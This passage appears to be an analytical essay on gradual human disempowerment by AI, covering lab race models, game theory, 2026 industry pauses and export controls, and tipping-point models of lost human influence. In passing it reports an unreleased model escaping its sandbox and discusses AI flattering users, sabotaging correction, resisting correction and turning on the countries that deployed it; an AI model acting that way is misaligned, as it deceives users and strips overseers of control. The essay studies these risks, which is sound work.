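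The ratings matter more to the adviser objection than the rates do. If users prefer advice that weakens their judgment, a company that tunes its product to their ratings may make the advice worse. Davidson imagines companies that could build truthful AI but don't, because their customers like flattery. He doubts that this would silence warnings altogether, since employees would have strong reasons to want honest systems for themselves. The rarity of severe cases also gives him some support, since most users may still be able to get useful advice when they ask for it.

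Good advice might also fail because the problem requires many people to act together. A co-author of the paper, commenting on Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), says that even AI representatives fully loyal to their users might not solve such problems. The co-author is unsure, and thinks it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. In an arms race, for example, brilliant AI diplomats on each side might find a settlement, or they might compete to make threats that nobody can withdraw. A side with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trap.

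The same comment compares future people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives. But other humans care only about growth, and they gain wealth faster because they don't have to look after monkeys. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Even the monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent. Their representatives foresee this and give honest advice throughout.

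This is a weaker reason for pessimism if the monkeys own most of the city at the start. People currently own nearly everything, and advisers could recommend that they protect their property early. The analogy applies best to people who start with little property.

### What happened to kings and landowners

Supporters of the argument often cite historical examples of powerful people who lost their position but kept their titles. Duvenaud mentions the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. It owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, but largely missed out on the new wealth. He also mentions kings, who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

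A reader of Davidson's post objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded. James II tried to defy it and lost his throne to a replacement who accepted much less power. After the French executed Louis XVI, British kings had good reason to give way peacefully. If so, a closer parallel would be AI systems taking over a few countries by force and the others then surrendering, which is much more like a conventional AI takeover.

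The reader's examples also contain decision points. Charles I could have compromised with Parliament. He had the authority and plenty of warning. A decline that took centuries could still depend on what particular kings did in particular years. The aristocracy fits the paper's argument better, because no one had to depose the landowners. They kept their estates while other people built a larger economy around them.

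The same reader thinks persuasion also played a part. Aristocrats read Voltaire, who mocked them, because few writers on their own side were as witty. A future in which AI writes the most engaging material and argues for giving AI more power might be similar, but talent would no longer be scarce. If AI can make almost any message entertaining, groups that favour human control might hold people's attention with 1% of their opponents' resources.

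### Acting while people are still needed

If the argument is right, people have the best chance to act while states still need taxpayers and soldiers and companies still need staff and customers. Duvenaud wants better forecasting, government and coordination before people lose real power. The paper proposes ways to measure and protect human influence for the same reason, but its authors admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. People now have the authority to act and could afford many possible measures, but nobody knows which would be enough.

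Davidson, however, thinks the slow pace is a reason to work first on sudden takeovers and coups, which might leave no time to respond. He expects that a gradual problem will become easier to understand as it develops and that people will have better AI to help them with it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post also doubts the value of acting early. Even if a small group in 1990 had foreseen the spread of fake news around 2020, it's hard to say what they could have done about it, since people who could see the problem failed to fix it.

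Waiting makes sense if people will still be able to correct the problem once they understand it. Davidson assumes they will, at least if AI isn't sabotaging them, but "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people would be losing this ability. Relying on waiting alone would therefore be risky, even if most research money should go to more sudden dangers for now.

The gradual process may not run to its end. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100, but he thinks people will most likely go some way down this path before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. A co-author, replying to comments on the original paper, says one reason to care about gradual disempowerment is that it makes a takeover more likely. A country that has already handed its offices, factories and army to AI systems would have much less to resist with if those systems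 turned against it.

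## Whether one company or government could have chosen otherwise

The people in the gradual stories who could stop usually say they carry on because somebody else would do the same thing a little later, perhaps with less care. A tells B this, and the boards in the production web act on it. To judge this reason, we need to ask separately whether an actor could refuse, whether it could survive refusing, and whether its refusal would change the outcome.

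These questions match the tests of authority, cost and effect, and their answers can differ. A chief executive can nearly always decline to start a training run. Her company might then lose its staff and customers, or it might do well while a competitor builds the same system. If it does well, she had a choice, but it made no difference to whether the system was built. That problem is also easier to fix, because she needs other companies to join her, while a company that would go under first needs protection from them.

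### How much one lab can delay

Suppose five equal labs are looking for the same breakthrough, and each finds it at random, at an average rate of 0.1 per year. The rates add up to 0.5 per year, so the expected wait for the first discovery is 1/0.5, or 2 years. If one lab stops, the total falls to 0.4 and the expected wait rises to 2.5 years.

So by stopping, the lab gains six months on average. It also gives up a one-in-five chance of being first, which is a loss if it would have been the most careful of the five. The value of the six months depends on how people use them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. In this example, one lab stopping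 alone wouldn't add that much time, but two labs stopping together would add 16 months.

The example leaves out several things that could make a lab's exit matter more or less.

| What happens | Combined yearly rate | Expected wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| All five labs continue | 0.5 | 2 |
| One stops | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| One stops and another copies it | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| One stops, and the others slow by a fifth without its published research | 0.32 | 3.1 |
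| One stops, and its staff speed up the others by a quarter | 0.5 | 2 |
| A leader with a rate of 0.3 stops, leaving four labs at 0.05 each | 0.2 | 5 |

A leader's refusal can therefore matter a great deal, and a follower's may not matter at all. One lab's research also helps other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, a lab can slow its rivals a little by withholding such information, without stopping any of its own work.

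Imitation is harder to measure. Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. He has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves the others. But the five-lab example assumes that no company ever copies another, which can't be right either.

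### A model of the race

The labs in that example can only continue or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how careful to be. Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

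A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team gains *se*ε/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the lower safety adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss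 when *s* = μ/(*en*), so that is the equilibrium level of safety, or complete safety if the figure is above 1.

With μ = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose complete safety, so there is no risk of disaster. Five teams each choose a safety level of 2/5, so the risk is 60%. Halving the enmity between the five teams doubles their safety level to 4/5 and cuts the risk to 20%.

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this example, because teams can see when they need to cut corners.

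| What the teams know (μ = 2, *e* = 1) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Both patterns have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. In that case, if capability matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak team is less likely to win. If capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

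One careful team achieves little under the same formulas. If one of the five teams that know nothing about capabilities switches to complete safety while the other four stay at 2/5, its chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%, and the risk of disaster drops only from 60% to 58%. If all five switched, the risk would vanish and each would still have a 20% chance of winning.

A leading team can be more cautious when its lead is known. When capabilities are public, it can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, because the team behind would have to take too much risk to catch up. OpenBrain is in roughly this position in *AI 2027* when it uses its lead to pause.

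The model has one race and one winner, and each team sets its safety level once. Real labs release AI systems every few months and can respond to what the others did last time, so they have more chances to reward each other's restraint.

### Two games with different endings

All five teams would be better off if they were all completely safe, but then any one of them could gain by being slightly less safe than the rest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The assurance game looks similar, but in it each side most wants everyone to be careful and rushes only because it fears the others will. The table gives one lab's payoffs in each game. Its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

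| Lab's choice | Rival's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 4 |
| Rush | Careful | 4 | 3 |
| Rush | Rush | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | Rush | 0 | 0 |

In the dilemma, each lab does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by being careful. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each lab gains by breaking the promise. A 2-point penalty for rushing would help, because being careful would then be the better choice in both cases.

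In the assurance game, being careful is the best reply to a careful rival. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects a payoff of 4*p* from being careful and 1 + 2*p* from rushing, so it should be careful whenever *p* is above one half. Both labs can choose to be careful, and neither will want to switch to rushing, as long as each has enough evidence that the other will be careful too.

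If one lab rushing ahead spoils the result for everyone, a lab has to believe that all its rivals will be careful, which is harder when there are more of them. With four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four will be is only about 41% (0.8^4).

Whether the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends mainly on what they think a company would get by winning recklessly. If they think it would probably lose control, they have little to gain by winning that way, and the game is closer to assurance. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it. A player in an assurance game would have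 that preference, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could publish the same words, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence.

### Free this year, constrained over decades

Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) suggests how real choices can coexist with an outcome that nobody seems able to change. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and reshapes society as it does so. Its critics study particular inventions closely and find people making choices throughout their development. Dafoe argues that both sides can be right at different scales. A historian who follows one design team will see many alternatives, while one who compares many societies over centuries may find the same technologies winning nearly everywhere.

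Dafoe's proposed mechanism is economic and military competition. A society can turn down a technology that would make it richer or stronger in war, but any rivals may then overtake it, conquer it or frighten it into adopting the technology. Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes work in much the same way.

Japan's history shows that a government can choose to hold back a military technology, and that outside pressure can end that choice. For more than two centuries, the Tokugawa rulers faced no serious military rival, and they restricted gun making and let their firearms fall behind. This lasted about as long as their isolation did. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades.

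On this account, an actor's freedom depends on how much competition it faces and how soon that competition would affect it. A lab with a six-month lead can use a month of it for safety work, but to hold back for ten years, it would have to change the competition itself.

### Restraint and compulsion in 2026

Events in 2026 offer a small test of this. In April, Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Nobody had ordered Anthropic to do this, so the decision was plainly its own. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders some time, but it covered the use of one model and left Anthropic and its rivals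 free to train others.

A government order was faster and blunter. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company responded by disabling both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell who was foreign. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. Access returned on July 1.

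One official was able to take a leading company's best products off the market for 19 days, and the company survived. Its rival OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, but it did so at the request of the same administration.

This passes the test of authority more easily than anything in the gradual stories, but it is a poor basis for an agreement. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, J. Benton Heath (2026) criticises the executive order on AI that came out the same month for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. A lab that doesn't know what rules its rivals face can't be confident that they will be careful. The June order also concerned access to finished models and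 did not directly slow the training of new ones.

Companies did slow training later in the year. Alex Heath reported in August (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026) that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI itself says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

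In November, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The difference between the two waits roughly indicates how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the same.

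Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, particularly after a week in which the shares had fallen below their initial price, but it counts against the idea that any delay is ruinous.

These cases fit Dafoe's account fairly well, since companies could refuse for weeks at a time and survive. They are weaker evidence about the longer run, because nobody has yet tried to hold back for years.

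### Could one country slow down?

Amodei sorts his proposals by who can carry them out. A company can give independent evaluators employee-like access on its own, as Anthropic has begun to do. Limits on the pace of progress require other companies to agree, and some such agreements are legally difficult without government support. Anything that binds China requires diplomacy. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

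Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks a slowdown in one country would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

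In the terms of the two games, Lifland's pause gives up valuable lead time to raise China's estimate of *p*. That makes sense if China would prefer a joint slowdown to a race and only doubts that America would keep to one. If China would rather win whatever America does, America gets little in return beyond the delay itself. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can be sure which is true, which is a reason to find out while America's lead is still long enough to give some of it up.

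The other disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei suggests it might be, a country with a lead can make a real choice on its own. If alignment takes longer, as Lifland thinks, that country can only start a negotiation.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed

Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and exceed each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman already have the authority to adopt such a limit at OpenAI. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. The proposal has changed what labs publish, but so far it hasn't changed what they are allowed to build.

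They suggest measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's perplexity figures earlier that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

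Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied within days. On December 4, he published Anthropic's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he doubts that the measure used in these curves can serve as a limit by itself. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a model can get better at both without its score changing.

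Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate how much progress such a cap would leave untouched. Among models published for anyone to run, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier. If that carried over to the leading labs, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. In the five-lab example, halving every lab's rate would still lengthen the expected wait from 2 years to 4, while one lab stopping altogether would lengthen it only to 2.5.

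The labs would also have to measure the same thing. Models read text in pieces called tokens. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 130, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 195. Their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.67, so the model that uses more tokens looks better. The labs could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but even a simple limit would require them to agree on details like this.

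In the race model, publishing these figures could make things worse, because labs that know exactly how they compare may cut more corners. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Whether the openness of November and December helps will therefore depend on whether the labs agree on a limit or keep racing with better information about one another.

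### Suppliers that everyone depends on

Even if no single lab can change the outcome, a company that supplies them all might. The most advanced AI chips come mostly from the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes them with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. If either company refused to sell, every lab would slow down at once, including those that didn't want to.

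In theory, ASML's board could affect the outcome more easily than any AI company's board could, by refusing to sell its chipmaking machines. But refusing would be costly, because the machines are central to its business and shareholders would ask why it had stopped selling them. A government can overrule the board whether it wants to sell or to stop selling, and doesn't depend on the sales to survive. The Dutch government already decides which countries may buy the machines and, with strong encouragement from the United States, has kept the most advanced ones out of China.

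Such controls hold back one competitor, which is different from slowing everybody down. In the race model, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, but if the controls also increase enmity, that reduces the benefit. If the lead and the enmity both double, the leader is exactly as careful as before. Controls also give the excluded country a strong reason to build its own machines, so a chokepoint is, in Dafoe's terms, another local freedom that competition wears away.

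Stopping the supply of chips would also take time to work. Labs would keep the chips they already had and could keep finding ways to do more with them. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently, not from having more of it. Chip controls also can't recall models that people have already downloaded. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) warns that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, and that export controls help only at the right chokepoints.

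A government that wanted to use the chip supply to slow all AI development would therefore have to act years before it needed the effect. It would also have to keep cheaper chips available to the hospitals, carmakers and phone companies that rely on the same factories, or it would soon lose the political support to continue.

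## How a point of no return can pass unnoticed

Competition explains why a company or government might carry on past the point where it would like to stop, but an actor with no rivals can make the same mistake. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined such a person in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

### A thousand acceptable steps

A man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can try all the settings, and then he must either stay where he was or move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week moving up seems to add no pain. At 1,000 he has $10 million, and he would gladly return all of it to be rid of the pain.

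His preferences are circular. He prefers each setting to the one before it, up to 1,000, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

People in the gradual stories often lack information, authority or allies. This man lacks none of them, and stopping costs him only $10,000. Each of his early weeks passes all four tests, because stopping for good in any of them would save him. But nothing makes this week a better time to stop than next week. A ministry that automates one more task every month could be in a similar position, if each change saves money and none noticeably affects how much say people have. Spreading the steps among many people would make it harder to assign blame, but the puzzle arises even when one person takes every step.

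### Choosing where to stop in advance

The usual advice is to pick a stopping point before starting. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) adapts a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The man compares only settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list, but finds 350 worse than one of them, he plans to stop at 300. This helps because he would always choose to move up if he compared only neighbouring settings.

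When he reaches 300, however, 301 still looks better. Quinn argues that a reasonable plan still binds him if it correctly anticipated the facts. He can also expect to regret dropping the plan, as the philosopher Michael Bratman points out, because the same temptation will return every week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) also describes stronger measures, such as setting a penalty for breaking a plan. Odysseus went further and had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

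Anthropic's revised safety policy, which no longer commits the company to stop on its own, raises the same issue. On Quinn's view, progress by rivals would justify the revision only if the company hadn't foreseen that progress when it made the commitment.

White objects that plans can't explain what the man does wrong, because someone who ends up at 1,000 without ever making a plan has clearly made a mistake too. White suggests that at each step the man should ask whether that step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start. An institution that never set itself a limit could ask the same question. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue instead that the whole pattern can be irrational even if no single step is. White replies that this doesn't tell the man what to do in any particular week.

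Budolfson's more practical objection, in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (2024), is that the man can't know at the outset where to stop, because briefly trying a setting doesn't show him what it is like to live with that much pain and money. Budolfson advises him to keep going until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop. Budolfson also gives the standard economist's reply that a best setting must exist, just as there is a best level of pollution to allow. In that case, moving past it is a mistake even though the man can't feel the difference.

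Budolfson's advice works if the man can still stop when he notices he has gone too far. If the best setting is 300 and he notices at 320, he lives with slightly too much pain. The advice would be terrible if the dial began to turn by itself at around 310, because by the time he noticed, he could no longer stop it.

### A threshold that looks like a plateau

A small model shows how people could pass such a threshold without noticing. Let *x* be human influence and *p* the pressure to delegate decisions to AI, and suppose that influence changes at the rate *x* − *x*³ − *p*. The equation is only an illustration and doesn't come from data. Its units are arbitrary, and *x* = 0 marks the middle of the scale, not a complete loss of influence.

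With no pressure, influence settles at either 1, the high state, or −1, the low state. As pressure rises, the high state falls gradually, reaching 0.79 when *p* = 0.3. But for positive *x*, *x* − *x*³ peaks at about 0.385, when *x* = 0.58. If *p* is higher than that peak, the high state no longer exists and influence falls from any positive level.

Removing the pressure that caused the fall isn't enough to reverse it. A society in the low state recovers only once *p* drops below about −0.385, which would mean pushing work back to people, perhaps by paying institutions to use less AI.

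Suppose influence is at 1 when pressure jumps to 0.005 above the threshold and stays there. Influence soon drops to about 0.7 and then almost stops falling, because *x* − *x*³ nearly balances *p*. By the standard approximation, this slow passage lasts π/√(0.005 × √3), or about 34 time units. Most of it would look to an observer like a stable new level. Influence takes about 32 time units to fall from 1 to 0, and then less than 2 to fall from 0 to −1.

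| Time since pressure rose | Human influence | Recovery requires pressure below |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.385 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | −0.58 | −0.385 |

For about the first 25 time units, cutting the pressure from 0.39 to 0.37 would be enough to restore the high state. By about unit 32, people would have to remove the pressure entirely, and soon after that they would have to reverse it. So people cross the threshold well before they lose their last chance to recover, and when they lose it depends on how much they can change the pressure. A government that could abolish the pressure has about seven units longer to act than one that can only trim it.

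Mathematicians have found the same gap in models of other systems. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) cites a description of ecosystems in this gap as "living dangerously on borrowed time". Li and colleagues (2016), in *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation*, derived the gap's length for conditions that worsen steadily. Applied to this model, their formula gives about 19 time units if pressure rises by 0.001 per time unit, and half that if it rises eight times as fast. *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point* (2014) finds that the best time for a small intervention is some time after the system crosses the threshold.

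The threshold in all these models comes from the choice of equations. If influence changed at the rate 1 − *x* − *p* instead, it would decline smoothly as pressure rose and recover fully whenever pressure fell. Only evidence about real institutions can show which kind of equation is closer to the truth.

### Erosion and the trigger

A shock can also push a society into the low state before pressure reaches the threshold. Kasirzadeh (2024) gives an example in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, called the accumulative hypothesis. AI causes many harms that are survivable separately but wear down society's resilience, and eventually an event that society could once have withstood causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the philosopher Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is by nature a decisive moment.

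Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers get into homes through networked fridges, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into wars. Christiano's story of automated systems failing together also starts with a shock to a weakened society, but Kasirzadeh's can happen without any AI system seeking influence.

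The threshold model can represent both parts of this account. Pressure does the eroding, and a sudden drop in influence is the trigger.

| Pressure | Smallest drop that tips society into the low state | Time for a small disturbance to shrink by about two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.38 | 0.11 | 5.3 |

A fragile society that survives one attack is still fragile when the next shock arrives. Reducing that fragility can lower the risk of collapse more than preventing one kind of trigger, though the trigger seems the natural place to look for a choice because it has a date and identifiable people, such as the attackers and those defending the grid. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a shock, which is equally likely to be any of five kinds and has a 50% chance of causing a collapse. Over 20 years, the chance of collapse is about 64%. Eliminating one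 kind of shock lowers it to 56%, while halving the chance that a shock causes a collapse lowers it to 40%.

The erosion is therefore usually the better place to look for human choice. Nobody controls all of it, but some people control parts of it. The head of a power company, for example, can keep crews who can restart the grid by hand, which would shorten a blackout whatever caused it. She has the authority, she knows that blackouts happen, and her company can probably afford it. She can't restore public trust, but distrust would cause much less harm in a two-day blackout than in a two-month one.

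One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere within weeks, but because the world recovered, it is weak evidence that the damage would be irreversible.

### Is there a critical level of AI capability?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to locate a threshold using data. Their model has two variables that both run from 0 to 1: human capability *H* and the share of work that people delegate, *D*. Capability changes at the rate

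α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first part is learning, which happens only through work people do themselves and is slow when they have little skill. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. People delegate more when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own and when others are delegating. As people lose skill, they delegate more and practise less, so they lose still more skill.

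Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of *K*, with 50 runs at each level. Below *K* = 0.80, human capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They put the critical level at about 0.85, where capability fell most steeply. When they varied their assumptions, the critical level stayed between 0.82 and 0.92. They call this a paradox because a better tool leaves people much less capable.

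The model's estimates of the rate of forgetting come from four earlier studies. Students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17% lower than others in exams without it. Doctors' detection rate for a type of growth in the colon fell by 21% after 12 weeks of working with AI assistance. The other two studies covered drivers who relied on GPS and pilots who relied on autopilot. Each study supplied one data point to estimate one unknown, so the model was bound to fit. The pilot figure also depends on a loose conversion, from 38% of pilots failing a task to pilots in general having lost about 38% of their ability.

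A larger test used 102 average maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounted for almost 95% of the variation. But Park and colleagues used each country's level of internet adoption as a fixed input for delegation, so the test checked the equation for learning and forgetting but not the loop between skill and delegation that produces the collapse. Internet use is also a crude measure of how much thinking people hand over, and scores could have fallen for many other reasons. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of a threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

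If the proposed threshold for *K* is right, AI has already crossed it. *K* was estimated by dividing AI systems' scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. The result was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces its figure to 0.83, just below the threshold. Whether GPT-4 crossed the threshold therefore depends on which bar exam estimate is correct, although later models score at least 0.94, which leaves less room for doubt. Test scores may also overstate what AI can do at work, in which case the real crossing would come later.

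One possible remedy in the model is to require people to do some of their tasks without AI. At *K* = 0.90, a 20% requirement raised their eventual capability from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still less than a third of full capability. A 40% requirement raised it to 0.53.

### What it would take for the loss to be permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful human influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. People might still be numerous and rich after such a loss. Losing a skill, or even most of one's influence, isn't yet a point of no return. Heavy dependence on AI and a temporary loss of control don't meet the definition either.

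Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep it or get it back. Two countries might let AI make the same number of decisions. If one still has working courts, trained officials and a second supplier of AI, it could change course, while a country without them might not be able to. An observer who looked only at who was making the decisions would miss this difference.

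Failing to regain control by a certain date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. If people haven't regained control by 2060, they might still regain it later. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why no realistic route back would open after that date.

Few claims of irreversibility meet this standard. In Park and colleagues' model, people who have lost nearly all their capability can still relearn it, and recovery takes between 28 and 78 time units, depending on how much of their ability to learn survives. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulates governments that keep responding to visible crises until they lose the expertise to question AI decisions. They reach the irreversible stage within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. But Sahoo treats this stage as irreversible because rebuilding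 the expertise would cost more than institutions would rationally spend, and that could change if institutions came to value the expertise more or if rebuilding it became cheaper. The case for permanence is stronger if AI systems resist correction, as in Clarke's account of lock-in.

This definition helps explain why a point of no return might pass unnoticed. Permanence depends on what can happen afterwards, so there may be no visible sign of it on the day itself. People can also make the opposite mistake and give up too early. In the threshold model, a society that learned at time 20 that it had crossed the threshold 20 units earlier might conclude that it was too late, even though a small cut in pressure would still save it.

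### Could an early warning come in time?

Systems close to a threshold often recover more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. In the threshold model, a small disturbance takes about ten times as long to fade at a pressure of 0.38 as at zero pressure. Park and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern in measures of human skill. A hospital could record how long its doctors take to return to their usual accuracy each time the AI goes down. If recovery took longer with each outage, that would be a reason to worry even while the ordinary figures still looked fine.

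This works only if conditions change slowly compared with the time it takes to recover. If pressure rises by 0.001 per time unit, it goes from 0.3 to the threshold in 85 units, long enough to watch many disturbances fade. If it rises by 0.1 per unit, it reaches the threshold in less than one unit, too little time for even one disturbance to fade. AI capability may be closer to the fast case. On Park and colleagues' measure, it rose from 0.57 to 0.86 in one generation of models, skipping the whole range in which a warning might have appeared.

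A large shock, like the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario, can also tip a society that is still some way from the threshold. Slow recovery has other causes, such as staff shortages, so some warnings would be false. Kasirzadeh wants a network of agencies to watch different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do, but doesn't specify which signals they should look for or what level would be dangerous. The agencies might be able to track proposed measures of human influence.

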